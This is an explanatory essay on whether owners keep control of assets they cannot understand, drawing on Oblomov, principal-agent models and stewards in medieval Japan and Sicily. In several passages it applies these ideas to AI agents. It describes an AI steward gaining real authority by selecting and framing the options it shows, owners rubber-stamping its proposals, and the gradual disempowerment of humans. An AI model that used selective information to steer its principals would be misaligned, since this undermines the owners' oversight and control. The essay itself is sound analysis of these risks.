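# Does legal ownership keep people in control of assets they no longer understand?

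## What an owner has, and what an owner can lose

People who own land, companies or other productive assets often let someone else run them. Landowners have employed agents for centuries, shareholders elect directors who hire managers, and some people now let AI systems manage accounts and spend money for them. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control. The owner keeps a legal right to the asset, but what else they keep varies widely, especially once they no longer understand it. The issue has drawn new attention because some people expect humans to stay in charge of an economy in which AI does the work, since humans will own it.

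Ivan Goncharov's novel *Oblomov* (1859, English translation 1915) gives a simple example. It opens with Ilya Oblomov, a landowner, lying in bed in a St Petersburg flat. The overseer who runs his inherited country estate has written to say that most of the crops will probably fail for lack of rain. He has sent gloomy letters like this for three years. When Oblomov reads the latest one aloud to his visitors, a hanger-on named Tarantiev immediately calls the overseer a thief. As proof, he cites an estate about thirty miles away where last year's harvest cleared the owner of debt.

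This is weak proof, since it concerns another estate and another year. Tarantiev also has a motive for criticizing the overseer, because he would like Oblomov to hand the property over to him. So the overseer may be lying, or it may really not have rained, and Oblomov has no way to tell. He could dismiss the overseer, but he worries that a replacement "might prove even worse".

Oblomov's childhood friend Schtoltz, who is good at business, eventually takes over running the estate. He appoints a new steward and sends Oblomov statements of accounts, which Oblomov does not read and cannot find when Schtoltz asks about them. Oblomov still owes his landlady ten thousand roubles on a promissory note, part of a scheme by which Tarantiev and the landlady's brother are taking the estate's income. Schtoltz ends the scheme. From then on the steward sends the income regularly, the peasants bring flour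 and poultry at Christmas, and the estate prospers, though Oblomov never goes to see it.

Goncharov invented this story, so it is not evidence of how often stewards cheat. It is useful because Oblomov hardly changes while the people around him do, which makes it easy to see which parts of his ownership depended on him and which depended on them.

### Four parts of ownership

Oblomov keeps legal title throughout. Legal title is a right, which a state recognises and enforces, to hold an asset, sell it and take its income. Neither the overseer nor Schtoltz ever claims to own the land.

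Oblomov's income, however, shrinks under the overseer, and he loses more of it through the promissory note. It recovers under the new steward, though Oblomov does nothing to bring this about.

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide what is done with an asset, and Oblomov has it over his estate throughout. Real authority is effective control over those decisions, with or without that right. The overseer has it first, followed by Schtoltz and his steward. Economists have a formal model of how the two kinds of authority separate, depending on who knows what. Oblomov has no more control over the estate once it prospers than he did when it was failing.

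An owner can also have public influence, meaning weight in law, politics and local life, which is distinct from control of the asset itself. Schtoltz urges Oblomov to go home, learn how his estate works and "attend the local elections". The thought of the council of nobles and sittings on the local bench fills Oblomov with gloom. He stays in town and takes no part in the district's affairs.

Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that only "discretionary property", which its holder is free to invest as he chooses, can serve as capital that brings political power. If that is right, an owner who has stopped choosing where his capital goes has given up the part of ownership that produces influence, though he may still buy a little influence with the income. Claassen also draws on Jeffrey Winters, who argues that the very rich in today's democracies no longer defend their property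 themselves and rely on the state's bureaucracy to do it. So the four parts of ownership can be separated but are not fully independent, because title lasts only as long as some state enforces it, and an owner without influence has little say in whether it does.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as the person with the right to decide whatever contracts about it leave out, a right they called residual control. Hart recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2016), that in the summer of 1983 they began to wonder why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. Their answer started from the fact that real contracts are incomplete, so somebody has to decide about whatever is missing. A writer on ProMarket, an economics site, credits them with bringing power, a common subject in political science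 and sociology, into a branch of economics that had ignored it.

Suppose Oblomov's overseer has instructions to sow rye in certain fields, collect the peasants' dues and send the money to Petersburg. Then the rain fails. The overseer could sell cattle to buy seed, or let the peasants off a year's dues so that they do not run away. His instructions cover neither, so the choice belongs to Oblomov. But Oblomov learns of the drought only because the overseer writes to him, and he would not know which course was sensible. In practice the overseer chooses, or makes a recommendation that Oblomov has no grounds for refusing. An owner who can't tell when his right of residual control applies gets little out of it.

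Hart later moved away from the theory. An article on VoxEU, another economics site, attributes this to a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they showed that people who can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them can often write a contract that works around the gaps. This is a serious problem for explaining the boundaries of firms by the gaps in contracts, but much less of a problem for using residual control to describe what an owner is entitled to decide.

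### Missing facts and missing competence

An owner can fail to understand an asset in two different ways. They may lack facts, such as how much rain fell, what the grain sold for, or how many tenants paid, which a truthful report or a visit can supply. Or they may lack the competence to judge any report, truthful or not, in which case more reports won't help.

Oblomov lacks facts, but his main trouble is that he cannot judge the ones he is given. When Tarantiev gives him a second account of the harvest, he is worse off, because he now has two stories and no way to choose between them. Schtoltz's accounts, which were presumably accurate, do him no good either. The only remedy offered that fits the problem is Schtoltz's advice to go and learn what sowing and grinding mean, and why a peasant is poor or rich.

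Hiring an auditor works well when an owner lacks facts, but an owner who lacks competence still has to choose the auditor and decide whether to believe him. An owner can also compare his rents with his neighbours' over several years, which is a more careful version of what Tarantiev did. This works only if results show up fairly soon and the neighbours' stewards are not all making the same mistake. Or he can judge the person managing the estate rather than the farming. Oblomov's estate recovered because he had known Schtoltz since boyhood and trusted him, not because he understood farming. But this method is unreliable, since Oblomov also trusted Tarantiev enough to sign a lease for him without reading it.

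Living far from an asset is different from not understanding it. An absentee owner lives away from the asset and leaves a steward to run it. A steward here means anyone, human or AI, who runs an asset for its owner, such as a land agent, an attorney or a company manager. The economist Thorstein Veblen popularized the phrase "absentee ownership" with his 1923 book of that name. Absent owners mainly lack facts. Someone who farmed for twenty years and then moved to the city might still spot a false harvest report. Living on the land does not guarantee competence either. Oblomov grew up on his estate, where at fourteen he still had a valet to pull on his stockings, and he left it knowing almost nothing about how it ran.

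The steward may be an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its own, for example by spending money or signing orders. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence slowly, without a sudden AI takeover, defines alignment in much the same way and applies it to whole economies and states as well as to single systems.

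An aligned AI agent with an ignorant owner would resemble Schtoltz's steward, who acted in the interests of a man who never checked. The owner might lack the competence and time to check the agent's work, but would not lack facts, since the agent could write as many reports as anyone cared to read. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely.

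### What would count as evidence

This section examines the expectation that humans could live as owners while AI does the work. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues against the view that, as AI automates more and more of the economy, humanity "will remain in the driving seat because of its ...", as a class of rentiers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument, in which AI takes over all labour, everyone gets equally good AI investment advice, and so everyone's existing capital grows at the same rate.

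People most often argue against this by pointing to landed elites. Millidge points out that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within one or two centuries were a minor force at best. Readers replied that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average.

Both could be right, because Millidge is talking about relative power and those readers are talking about money. The expectation has the same ambiguity, since a life of leisure requires only income, while a place in the driving seat requires real authority and public influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future, which they call relative disempowerment, that would provide the first without the second. In it, people stay wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps through owning capital, while their part in economic decisions dwindles.

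A historical case counts against the expectation that ownership keeps people in control if the owner kept title but could no longer direct the asset. It counts in favour if an owner who did not understand the asset still got what he wanted from it. Oblomov's story contains an episode of each kind. The favourable kind can easily mislead, because an owner who comes to want only what the steward delivers will always look satisfied. At the start, Oblomov has plans for reforming the estate that he has been considering for years. By the end he has dropped them and wants only quiet and regular meals, which he gets.

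We learn little about who is in charge from years without disputes between owner and steward. Records of who prevailed when they disagreed are better evidence. Dismissals are part of that evidence, but the right to dismiss a steward helps an owner only as far as he can find a better one, and Oblomov doubted that he could.

The same four questions apply to a Sicilian estate, a Prussian noble family, a company's shareholders and a person with an AI agent:

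| Measure | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Could the owner still hold the asset, sell it and take its income? | Deeds, sales, court rulings, confiscations |
| Income | Did the money actually reach the owner? | Rents, dividends, debts |
| Real authority | When owner and steward disagreed, who got his way? | Dismissals, ignored orders, quarrels over leases |
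| Public influence | Did the owner still carry weight in law, politics and local life? | Offices, parliamentary seats, elections |

Cases like these can show, step by step, how an owner loses or keeps control, but not how likely either outcome is, partly because survivors are easier to see. A commenter on Millidge's post answered the point about rich heirs by asking what happened to the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty, and remarked that people notice the royal houses that survived. It is also unclear whom to count. Another commenter gave 168 English and 154 Scottish peers for 1707, against perhaps three to four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe as a whole. A survival rate for the few hundred British peers would be a very poor guide to the fate of the millions.

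It is also hard to tell why families lost their estates. Conquest, revolution and land reform took land from owners who knew every field as well as from owners who had never visited, so a family's ruin may have had nothing to do with its stewards. Past stewards were all human, and they grew old, wanted land and standing for their own children, and could be taken to court. An AI agent may differ on each of these points, and some of the differences may help the owner while others hurt him.

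A single well-documented case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. One ignorant owner who did well for decades under an honest steward is enough to show that ignorance does not always ruin an owner. Likewise, if agents ran a property against the wishes of an owner with perfect title, then title does not always bring control.

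## What economic theory predicts when the steward knows more than the owner

The theory of residual control is fairly optimistic about owners. Hart explains it with a power plant built beside a coal mine to burn its coal. The two businesses sign a long contract on quantity, quality and price, but they can't list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't prohibit it. Because the plant has no cheap way to get coal from elsewhere, the mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call hold-up.

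If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, she could have ordered its manager to dig low-ash coal and fired him if he refused. In the theory that Hart developed with Grossman and then with John Moore, someone who buys an asset buys this final say over it, and she has it even if she is no good at mining. But a manager without the final say has less reason to come up with a new idea if he needs permission to try it and expects the owner to take part of the gain.

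Ownership gives less control to someone who does not understand the asset, for two reasons. Buying the mine achieves little if only its current manager can run it, because that manager can still demand a huge raise for digging the cleaner coal. Grossman, Hart and Moore also assume that both sides can see what the contract left out, which an owner like Oblomov often can't.

### Why an uninformed owner says yes

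Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled an owner who may know less than her steward. At least three projects are possible, and at first they all look the same to both of them. On an estate, the projects might be sowing rye, grazing sheep or leasing the land to a neighbour. They differ in the profit they would bring the owner and in the private benefit they would bring the steward, such as perks, useful experience, a better reputation or less work. Doing nothing brings both of them zero. At least one project would be a disaster for the owner and at least one for the steward, so neither will pick one blindly.

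The owner's best project would earn her a profit of B, and the steward's favourite, which may be the same project, would give him a private benefit of b. If the steward's favourite goes ahead, the owner's expected profit is αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures congruence. His favourite is as good for her as her own when α is 1, and almost worthless to her when α is near 0. If her favourite goes ahead, his expected benefit is βb, where β measures congruence from his side. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one.

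Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The owner learns everything with probability E and the steward with probability e, and whoever doesn't learn everything learns nothing. Each can raise these odds by working harder, but the effort needed rises steeply as the probability nears 1. The steward then makes a recommendation and the owner decides.

If the owner knows the payoffs, she chooses her own favourite and gets B, whatever the steward recommends. If only the steward knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

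EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of becoming informed.

The owner in the middle case has the right to refuse the steward's project. But refusing earns her nothing, and choosing a different project blindly risks disaster, while the steward's project is worth αB on average. So she sensibly accepts it, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping. The steward then has real authority, although the owner keeps all her formal authority. Oblomov kept an overseer he had doubts about for a similar reason.

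This result assumes that the steward never wants a project that would lose the owner money. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. Suppose there are three projects, one of which would lose her money, and the steward can back up his claims with evidence she can check. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal isn't the losing one, though she still has no say between the other two. So formal authority can protect an owner who lacks facts from the worst outcome, but only if she can recognise the evidence, which an owner who lacks competence may be unable to do.

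The model also assumes that the owner knows α. In practice, α is often the hardest thing to find out, as it was for Oblomov.

### Income and control fall at different rates

As an invented example, suppose B is 100 and the steward knows the payoffs 90% of the time, leaving aside the cost of becoming informed.

| Congruence (α) | Owner's chance of knowing (E) | Owner's payoff | How often the steward's choice prevails |
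|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 86 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 72 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 59 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 18 | 90% |

In the top row, the owner knows the payoffs half the time and earns 100 when she does, which contributes 50. In the other half, the steward knows them with probability 0.9 and picks his favourite project, which is worth 80 to her, so this contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 36. If she stops learning anything, she relies entirely on the steward's choices and earns 0.9 × 80 = 72. Her income falls from 86 to 72, about a sixth, and she loses all of her control. If the steward's interests are further from hers, the same loss of knowledge reduces her income by more than two thirds.

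The last column is the same for both stewards, so knowing only who made the decisions would not be enough to tell the comfortable owner from the one being ruined. Someone who looked only at the first owner's income might not notice that she had stopped deciding anything.

The right to overrule is worth whatever the owner would lose by handing the decision to the steward for good. Aghion and Tirole work out her payoff in that case, where she can only make suggestions, and only when he has none of his own. With the numbers in the top row she would get 77 instead of 86, so the right is worth 9 to her. In general it is worth Ee(1 − α)B if both people work as hard as before, because it matters only when owner and steward both know the payoffs and disagree about what to do. If E is zero, the owner never learns the payoffs, and she could sign the right away without losing any income.

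That is a bleak result for formal authority, but it covers only one decision. An owner who keeps the right to decide, rather than signing it away, can use it later if she learns more or finds an adviser she trusts.

### When ignorance pays

Holding the steward's effort at 90% was a simplification. He works to get b, which he gets only if the owner doesn't overrule him, so he puts less effort into learning the payoffs when she is more likely to know them. Suppose his cost of effort rises with the square of e, and he would reach 0.9 under an owner who never learns anything. Under an owner who knows the payoffs half the time, he would reach only 0.45. At α = 0.8, the half-informed owner gets 68, less than the 72 she would get by knowing nothing. At α = 0.2, she gets 54.5, compared with 18 for the ignorant owner. So an owner can gain from staying ignorant, but only if the steward wants nearly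 the same things as she does.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with models of theft and fraud, in which everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking always improves behaviour. In their own model the steward is looking for good ideas rather than cheating, and an owner who keeps replacing his ideas with hers discourages him. An owner who audits the accounts carefully and leaves the farming to the steward might therefore keep him both honest and motivated.

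It is unclear how much of this carries over to an AI agent. If the system works equally hard whether or not its owner overrules it, staying ignorant no longer gets her extra effort, and she has more to gain from learning. The incentive problem may instead shift to the people around the system. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what she wants, but the person needs a reason to learn about the options. If she wants him to keep learning, she is more likely to leave the decision with him, invest less in making the AI reliable, and adopt one that may be biased. A very good AI steward could therefore leave its owner without the human experts who might have checked its work.

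Stewards can also affect how much an owner knows. Aghion and Tirole consider a steward who has early information that would make the owner's own investigation easier. He can expect βb if she becomes informed, and he gets b with probability e if she stays ignorant, so he shares the information only if β is greater than e. A steward who knows the payoffs 90% of the time would keep quiet unless he expected more than nine tenths of his benefit from the owner's favourite project. In the basic model, a steward whom nobody can overrule always does better if the owner knows more, because she can help him when he doesn't know the payoffs himself. The right to overrule can therefore leave an owner less informed when she and her steward want different things, which is when she most needs to know.

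### Conditions that give stewards more authority

Aghion and Tirole describe several circumstances that increase a steward's real authority while the owner keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload, because an owner who divides her attention among many stewards knows less about each. Critics of the big conglomerates of the 1960s complained that headquarters was in charge of too many businesses to understand or influence their strategies. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-designed organisation always has somewhat more subordinates than the owner can comfortably supervise, because being too busy makes her promise not to interfere believable. She could not achieve this by promising to take her afternoons off, since she could always come back.

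Urgency also matters, because the project earns nothing while the owner investigates. Suppose she has about a 10% chance of working out the right answer in each month she spends on it. She should then approve the steward's proposal at once if α is above about 0.09 when the opportunity will last only one month, or above about 0.55 when it will last a year. A steward with a project she would dislike therefore has a motive to propose it late, although that may make her suspicious. If AI labour is as fast as Kulveit and colleagues expect, many decisions could be urgent in this sense.

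Some owners hold back deliberately. A superior who deals with many subordinates over the years can build a reputation for stepping in only when a project would lose money, which encourages subordinates to look for good projects. To an outsider, this looks like rubber-stamping, but she knows what she is approving and could stop it. Aghion and Tirole's abstract also lists lenient rules among the factors that increase a subordinate's authority. They don't model such rules separately, although they note that rules limiting what subordinates may do can raise congruence.

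Stewards also gain authority when owners can measure performance better. If the owner can measure profit, she can tie the steward's pay to it. He then works harder to find good projects, and she has less reason to check them. If the pay is worth more to him than getting his own favourite project, he always recommends hers. The steward then decides almost everything, and the owner gives up little beyond his pay. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

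Several owners can be weaker than one. If ten partners share the profit equally, each gets a tenth of the benefit of investigating and may leave the work to the others. This is a common explanation for why shareholders are weak owners. But ten partners may find out more than one if each can easily learn a little and no one can learn much. If the partners want different things, a steward can sometimes get his way by playing them off against each other.

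An owner may also let the steward act first and keep the right to stop him afterwards. If stopping a project costs c, she will do it only when she would gain more than c. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president or taking over a company. This cost can grow over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which treats public bodies' use of AI as delegation to an agent, argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs make the delegation hard to revoke. If c exceeds the most the owner could gain, she will never step in, even though she still has the right to.

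Contracts can help an owner who cannot judge a manager's decisions but can read a financial figure. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital deals, in which investors often gain control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The investor does not need to judge the company's technology, but she does need to know what to do with the company once she controls it, and the manager must not be able to fake the figure.

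This makes real authority difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest asking people in questionnaires, seeing who benefits from decisions, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal, so an owner who never overrules anyone may be very powerful or quite powerless. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation court when they want something. This would work well on an old estate, where letters and petitions often show whether tenants went to the landlord or to his agent.

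### Officials who own nothing

Aghion and Tirole took their approach from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (English translation 1947) describes officials who own neither their posts nor the offices, equipment and money they work with. They must account for how they use what the organisation provides, and keep their own property strictly separate from the organisation's. Yet these officials run the organisation, and Weber thought no other form of administration was as precise, stable or reliable.

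Officials get their posts through examinations and diplomas. Weber observes that in the modern state only ministers and presidents need no technical qualification for office. He sees a private entrepreneur's position as belonging to its holder, just as a monarch's does. The people with final authority therefore get their positions through election, inheritance or purchase, while their subordinates are chosen for their expertise. Frederick the Great ran into this problem in Prussia, where his decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

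Weber's rules make it hard for an official to turn his control into property of his own, because he earns a fixed salary, must account for every sum and can't sell or bequeath his post. But the rules don't help the owner judge his advice. Weber contrasts this pure type of bureaucracy with arrangements in which the holder of an office has a private claim on its income, or has leased or bought the office. A landowner who leases a whole estate to a middleman for a fixed sum has moved far from the pure type and lost much of the protection that came with it.

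### What happens when the knowledge can move

So far the steward's knowledge has stayed with the steward. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, hard to put into words and quickly out of date, so a central planner can never collect it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a model in the tradition of Grossman, Hart and Moore to ask what follows if AI can collect it.

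One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager runs a shop with ovens and knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The ovens are useless without that knowledge. The parties first agree on who will own what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, and finally they divide the proceeds. Each person's share depends on what he adds to every group that could form, including what he could earn alone if talks broke down.

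Their Proposition 2 shows that if the manager cannot pass his knowledge on to anyone else, total proceeds are higher when he owns the ovens. Headquarters has the same incentive to work either way, because ovens without the knowledge are worth nothing to it. The manager has a stronger incentive if he owns them, because whatever he learns about the neighbourhood also raises what he could earn alone. The result compares only total proceeds, and it assumes that the parties agree on ownership together. A headquarters that already owns the ovens may keep them if it prefers a large share of a smaller total.

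The balance changes when AI makes the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that AI can make written records much easier to use, pick up unwritten skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no person could feasibly list. A shopkeeper once had an advantage in knowing which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find such habits in its sales data.

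Headquarters can then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and whether central ownership is better depends on how much the cafés gain from central coordination. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let a be the share of that value he could realise alone. Central ownership is certainly better if λ is greater than 1 + 3a, and it may be better below that. If a is 0.2, a λ above 1.6 is enough.

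Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only K of N cafés, the threshold for λ becomes (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and an a of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them, and about 1.2 if it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity and make knowledge easier to move, and both changes favour central control.

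They point to businesses that centralised well before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." They also cite the four largest firms' share of American retail sales, which rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That is weaker evidence, since retail could have become concentrated for many other reasons.

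Some forces favour local control. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and some decisions can't wait for a distant controller. Laws and professional licences may require a human on the spot. Local managers can also gain know-how that only headquarters used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect control to centralise where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

### Does this help owners?

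In the café model, headquarters owns the assets, gives the orders and understands the information, but these roles can belong to three separate parties. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about the trade inherits a café, her manager runs it well, and an outside company supplies an AI system that learns everything the manager knows.

The café's owner gains something from having her manager's knowledge recorded, even if she never understands the records. Hart's mine manager was powerful because nobody could replace him, but somebody can once his knowledge can be copied. The café's owner could dismiss her manager and give the records to a new one. This works only if the copy is hers. If the supplier holds it and she can't take it elsewhere, the supplier becomes indispensable in the manager's place, and it may be running thousands of other cafés. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes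 a similar problem in public bodies, where outside vendors, standardised tools and existing infrastructure reduce the control of whoever is formally in charge.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, copying the manager's knowledge raises E, and so gives the owner more real authority, only if she can understand the copy. A retired baker who inherited the café might learn a great deal from a good report. Someone who has never run a business would probably learn little, and nobody could learn much from patterns that no human can list. With that sort of knowledge, the AI may raise e by finding better projects, and may raise or lower α depending on its alignment, but the owner keeps approving what it recommends.

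*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that support decisions. It argues that a system that chooses which options to show managers and how to describe the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. The paper also draws on work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates tend to give selective information and that competition between opposing advocates keeps this in check. An owner could copy this by asking two rival AI systems to criticise each other's proposals. This should help most when one system can point to a mistake that a layperson can see. When the mistake is too technical for the owner to see, a second opinion does not help her.

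An owner who dismisses her steward and hires another with the same records is as dependent as she was before. Transferable knowledge mainly strengthens whoever holds it and can act on it, which is sometimes the owner, as it was at Mrs. Fields.

### What the models leave out

In these models, a steward obeys when the owner overrules him. In real life someone has to make him obey, usually the state. Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, defines the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory, so that others may use force only as far as the state allows. An owner's formal authority therefore depends on what courts and police will do for her. If they are weak, distant or friendly with the steward, she may be unable to stop him even when she knows exactly what he is doing, and the formula will overstate her payoff.

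Force can also outweigh knowledge and usefulness. Slave economies could not function without slaves, yet slaves had almost no power over their owners. The indispensable manager in Hart's example can set his own pay because he is free to quit. So a steward who knows far more than his owner will not always have more power, and what he can do with his knowledge depends on the law and on who has the weapons.

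The equations also mostly leave out politics, with no term for a land tax, a confiscation or an owner's seat in parliament. Outside their model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, that firms which control AI systems may also control what people read, and that people may have less reason to get an education if AI lowers the return on it. These are reasons to expect the owner of a large headquarters to gain public influence while many smaller owners lose it.

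The steward in these models also cannot grow rich. Aghion and Tirole keep B, α and β fixed, and their steward earns a constant wage and private benefits that he cannot save. A real steward who takes a little from each harvest can lend his employer money after twenty years, lease her land or buy the farm next door. The theory of residual control even suggests that he should end up as the owner, since Hart and Moore conclude that assets should belong to the people who are indispensable to them. In such models, he usually fails to become the owner because he lacks money. Once he has it, he can offer the owner a fair price, and she may be glad to sell. He can also call in a debt she can't repay, or stay on the land unless she manages to remove him.

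## Estates whose stewards took over: medieval Japan, Sicily and Ireland

Stewards in medieval Japan and nineteenth-century Sicily kept rents they owed, acquired land they had managed for other people, and had armed men on the spot if the owner objected. In Ireland, the tenants ended up with the land instead, and the state lent them the money to buy it. In all three countries, many absentee owners kept their legal title long after they had stopped deciding what happened on their estates.

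### Japanese proprietors and the jitō

From the eighth century onwards, Japanese court nobles, temples and shrines built up private estates called shōen. *The Estate System* describes a hierarchy of people who each had a right to part of the income from the same land. A provincial landholder who couldn't get a tax exemption would sometimes sign his land over to a noble or great temple that could, and might stay on to manage it. The noble or temple, called the proprietor, then held the most valuable right. By the late twelfth century some proprietors had won complete immunity for their estates, and provincial officials could not enter them even to chase a criminal. Because getting the exemption took good connections with the government, a proprietor's income depended on public influence from the start.

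In 1185, after winning a civil war, the warrior Minamoto Yoritomo began placing his own men on estates as jitō, or military stewards. His government, the shogunate, was based in Kamakura and ruled alongside the imperial court in distant Kyoto. The jitō kept the peace, raised soldiers for Yoritomo and took a share of the estate's income. They were also supposed to ensure that the proprietor received his share. But the shogunate chose the jitō, so a proprietor could not simply dismiss a bad one. After a failed revolt in 1221, the shogunate confiscated the rebels' lands and made its loyal retainers jitō there too, as Nagahara explains in *The decline of the shōen system* (1990).

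Jitō often withheld the proprietor's rent or occupied land they had no right to. Proprietors sued, and some of these lawsuits ended in a jitō-uke, a contract under which the jitō ran the whole estate in return for a fixed yearly payment. *The Development of Feudal Institutions through the Muromachi Period*, a chapter in a collection of Japanese documents, includes a translated example from 1308 for the district of Yasumoto in Bingo province. It gave the jitō management of the land "in perpetuity" for 45 kan a year (45,000 of the smallest unit of money) and barred the proprietor's representative from entering. Stewards were now keeping proprietors off the estates much as proprietors had once used their immunity to keep government officials off.

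The arrangement protected the proprietor's income from bad local harvests, because the jitō owed the full amount anyway. Only a serious crop failure across the whole country could change the sum, and the jitō could then ask the proprietor to send an inspector. So the proprietor could check his land's yield only when his steward had a reason to show him. Farming methods improved a great deal over the following period, but if yields rose, the proprietor would gain nothing and might not hear about it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proprietor of Yasumoto had signed away most of his chance of knowing the payoffs.

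The penalties also favoured the jitō. If the proprietor broke the agreement, the jitō could withhold half the rent, which he already held. If the jitō broke it, the proprietor could cancel the contract, sue him and send an official back into the estate office, but the official could do little if the jitō's men would not let him in.

At Tomida, an estate in Owari province, the jitō had worked since 1211 under a contract of this kind, signed by the shogun's regent, but rent still went unpaid. The proprietor sued, then dropped the suit in 1327 in return for a new promise of 110 kan a year. He stopped sending inspectors but kept control of some fields that his own people ran directly. If the jitō broke the new promise, either the estate would go back under the proprietor's control or the contract of 1211, which had already failed, would apply again.

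Some proprietors instead divided the estate itself, giving up part of the land to keep authority over the rest, an arrangement called shitaji chūbun. The temple of Kongō Sanmai-in, which owned the Kamizaki estate, had a dispute with the jitō there that went to trial, and the two sides argued their case three times. In 1318 they settled by splitting the fields, hills and rivers in half, and each agreed to stay out of the other's part. Unlike the proprietor of Yasumoto, who kept his whole title, the temple lost half of its own, but it could decide what happened on its remaining land as long as the jitō respected the boundary.

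Historians describe the shogunate's role differently. *The Development of Feudal Institutions through the Muromachi Period* says it encouraged such settlements, partly to strengthen the jitō and partly to end disputes. Nagahara writes that it struggled to preserve the estate system and to restrain the jitō. Both accounts may be right, but for different decades. According to *The Estate System*, Yoritomo tended to support the civilian proprietors, but later shoguns found this difficult. After the Mongol invasions of the late thirteenth century, they also had many warriors to reward and not enough land rights to give them. When a proprietor sued his jitō, the military government hearing the case had to judge one of its own men.

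The shogunate at Kamakura fell in 1333. The next shogunate depended on military governors to enforce its decrees and could not stop them from enlarging their own holdings, often at the proprietors' expense. Temples and shrines held on to their land rights more stubbornly than most other proprietors. In the late sixteenth century the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi surveyed the country's farmland and established the provincial lords as its owners, which ended what remained of the proprietors' claims. The proprietors had kept their title for about four hundred years after the first jitō arrived, but towards the end the income from it depended largely on what local warriors were willing to send.

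### Sicilian landlords and their leaseholders

Before the nineteenth century a few noble families owned most of the land in Sicily, much of it in great estates called latifundia, and many of them preferred to live in Palermo or Naples. Some hired overseers (Pavlov and Sardell, *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, 2021). Others leased their land to gabelloti, who paid the lord a rent and sublet plots to peasants. Whereas in Japan a military government had put soldiers on the proprietors' land, Sicilian lords let their overseers and gabelloti recruit campieri, armed guards who protected the estates and policed the peasants.

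For a long time the lords also appointed militias, collected taxes and administered justice. Between 1583 and 1748 the share of Sicilians under their direct jurisdiction rose from 44% to 58%. In 1812 a new constitution abolished feudal privileges, along with the lords' judicial and civic duties. *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2017) describes the decades of revolt and banditry that followed, when several lords fled and left their estates to the gabelloti. The easiest way for a gabelloto to find a guard was to hire a bandit, because the bandit's old companions would then leave the estate alone. The bandits robbed landowners who could not afford such guards and charged them for the return of their goods and animals.

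Much of the land then changed hands. Reforms between 1812 and 1863 raised the number of landowners from 2,000 to 20,000, and according to Pavlov and Sardell, gabelloti bought the vast majority of the property. Blok (1969), in *Mafia and peasant rebellion as contrasting factors in Sicilian latifundism*, describes a rising rural middle class that gradually replaced the feudal elite by acquiring most of the land that came on the market. Dimico and colleagues, however, think the reform of 1812 left the barons' power largely intact, at least at first, because few small farmers could afford the land at auction. When a baron did sell, his leaseholder was an obvious buyer because he had the money and knew what the land was worth, and other bidders may have been wary of his guards.

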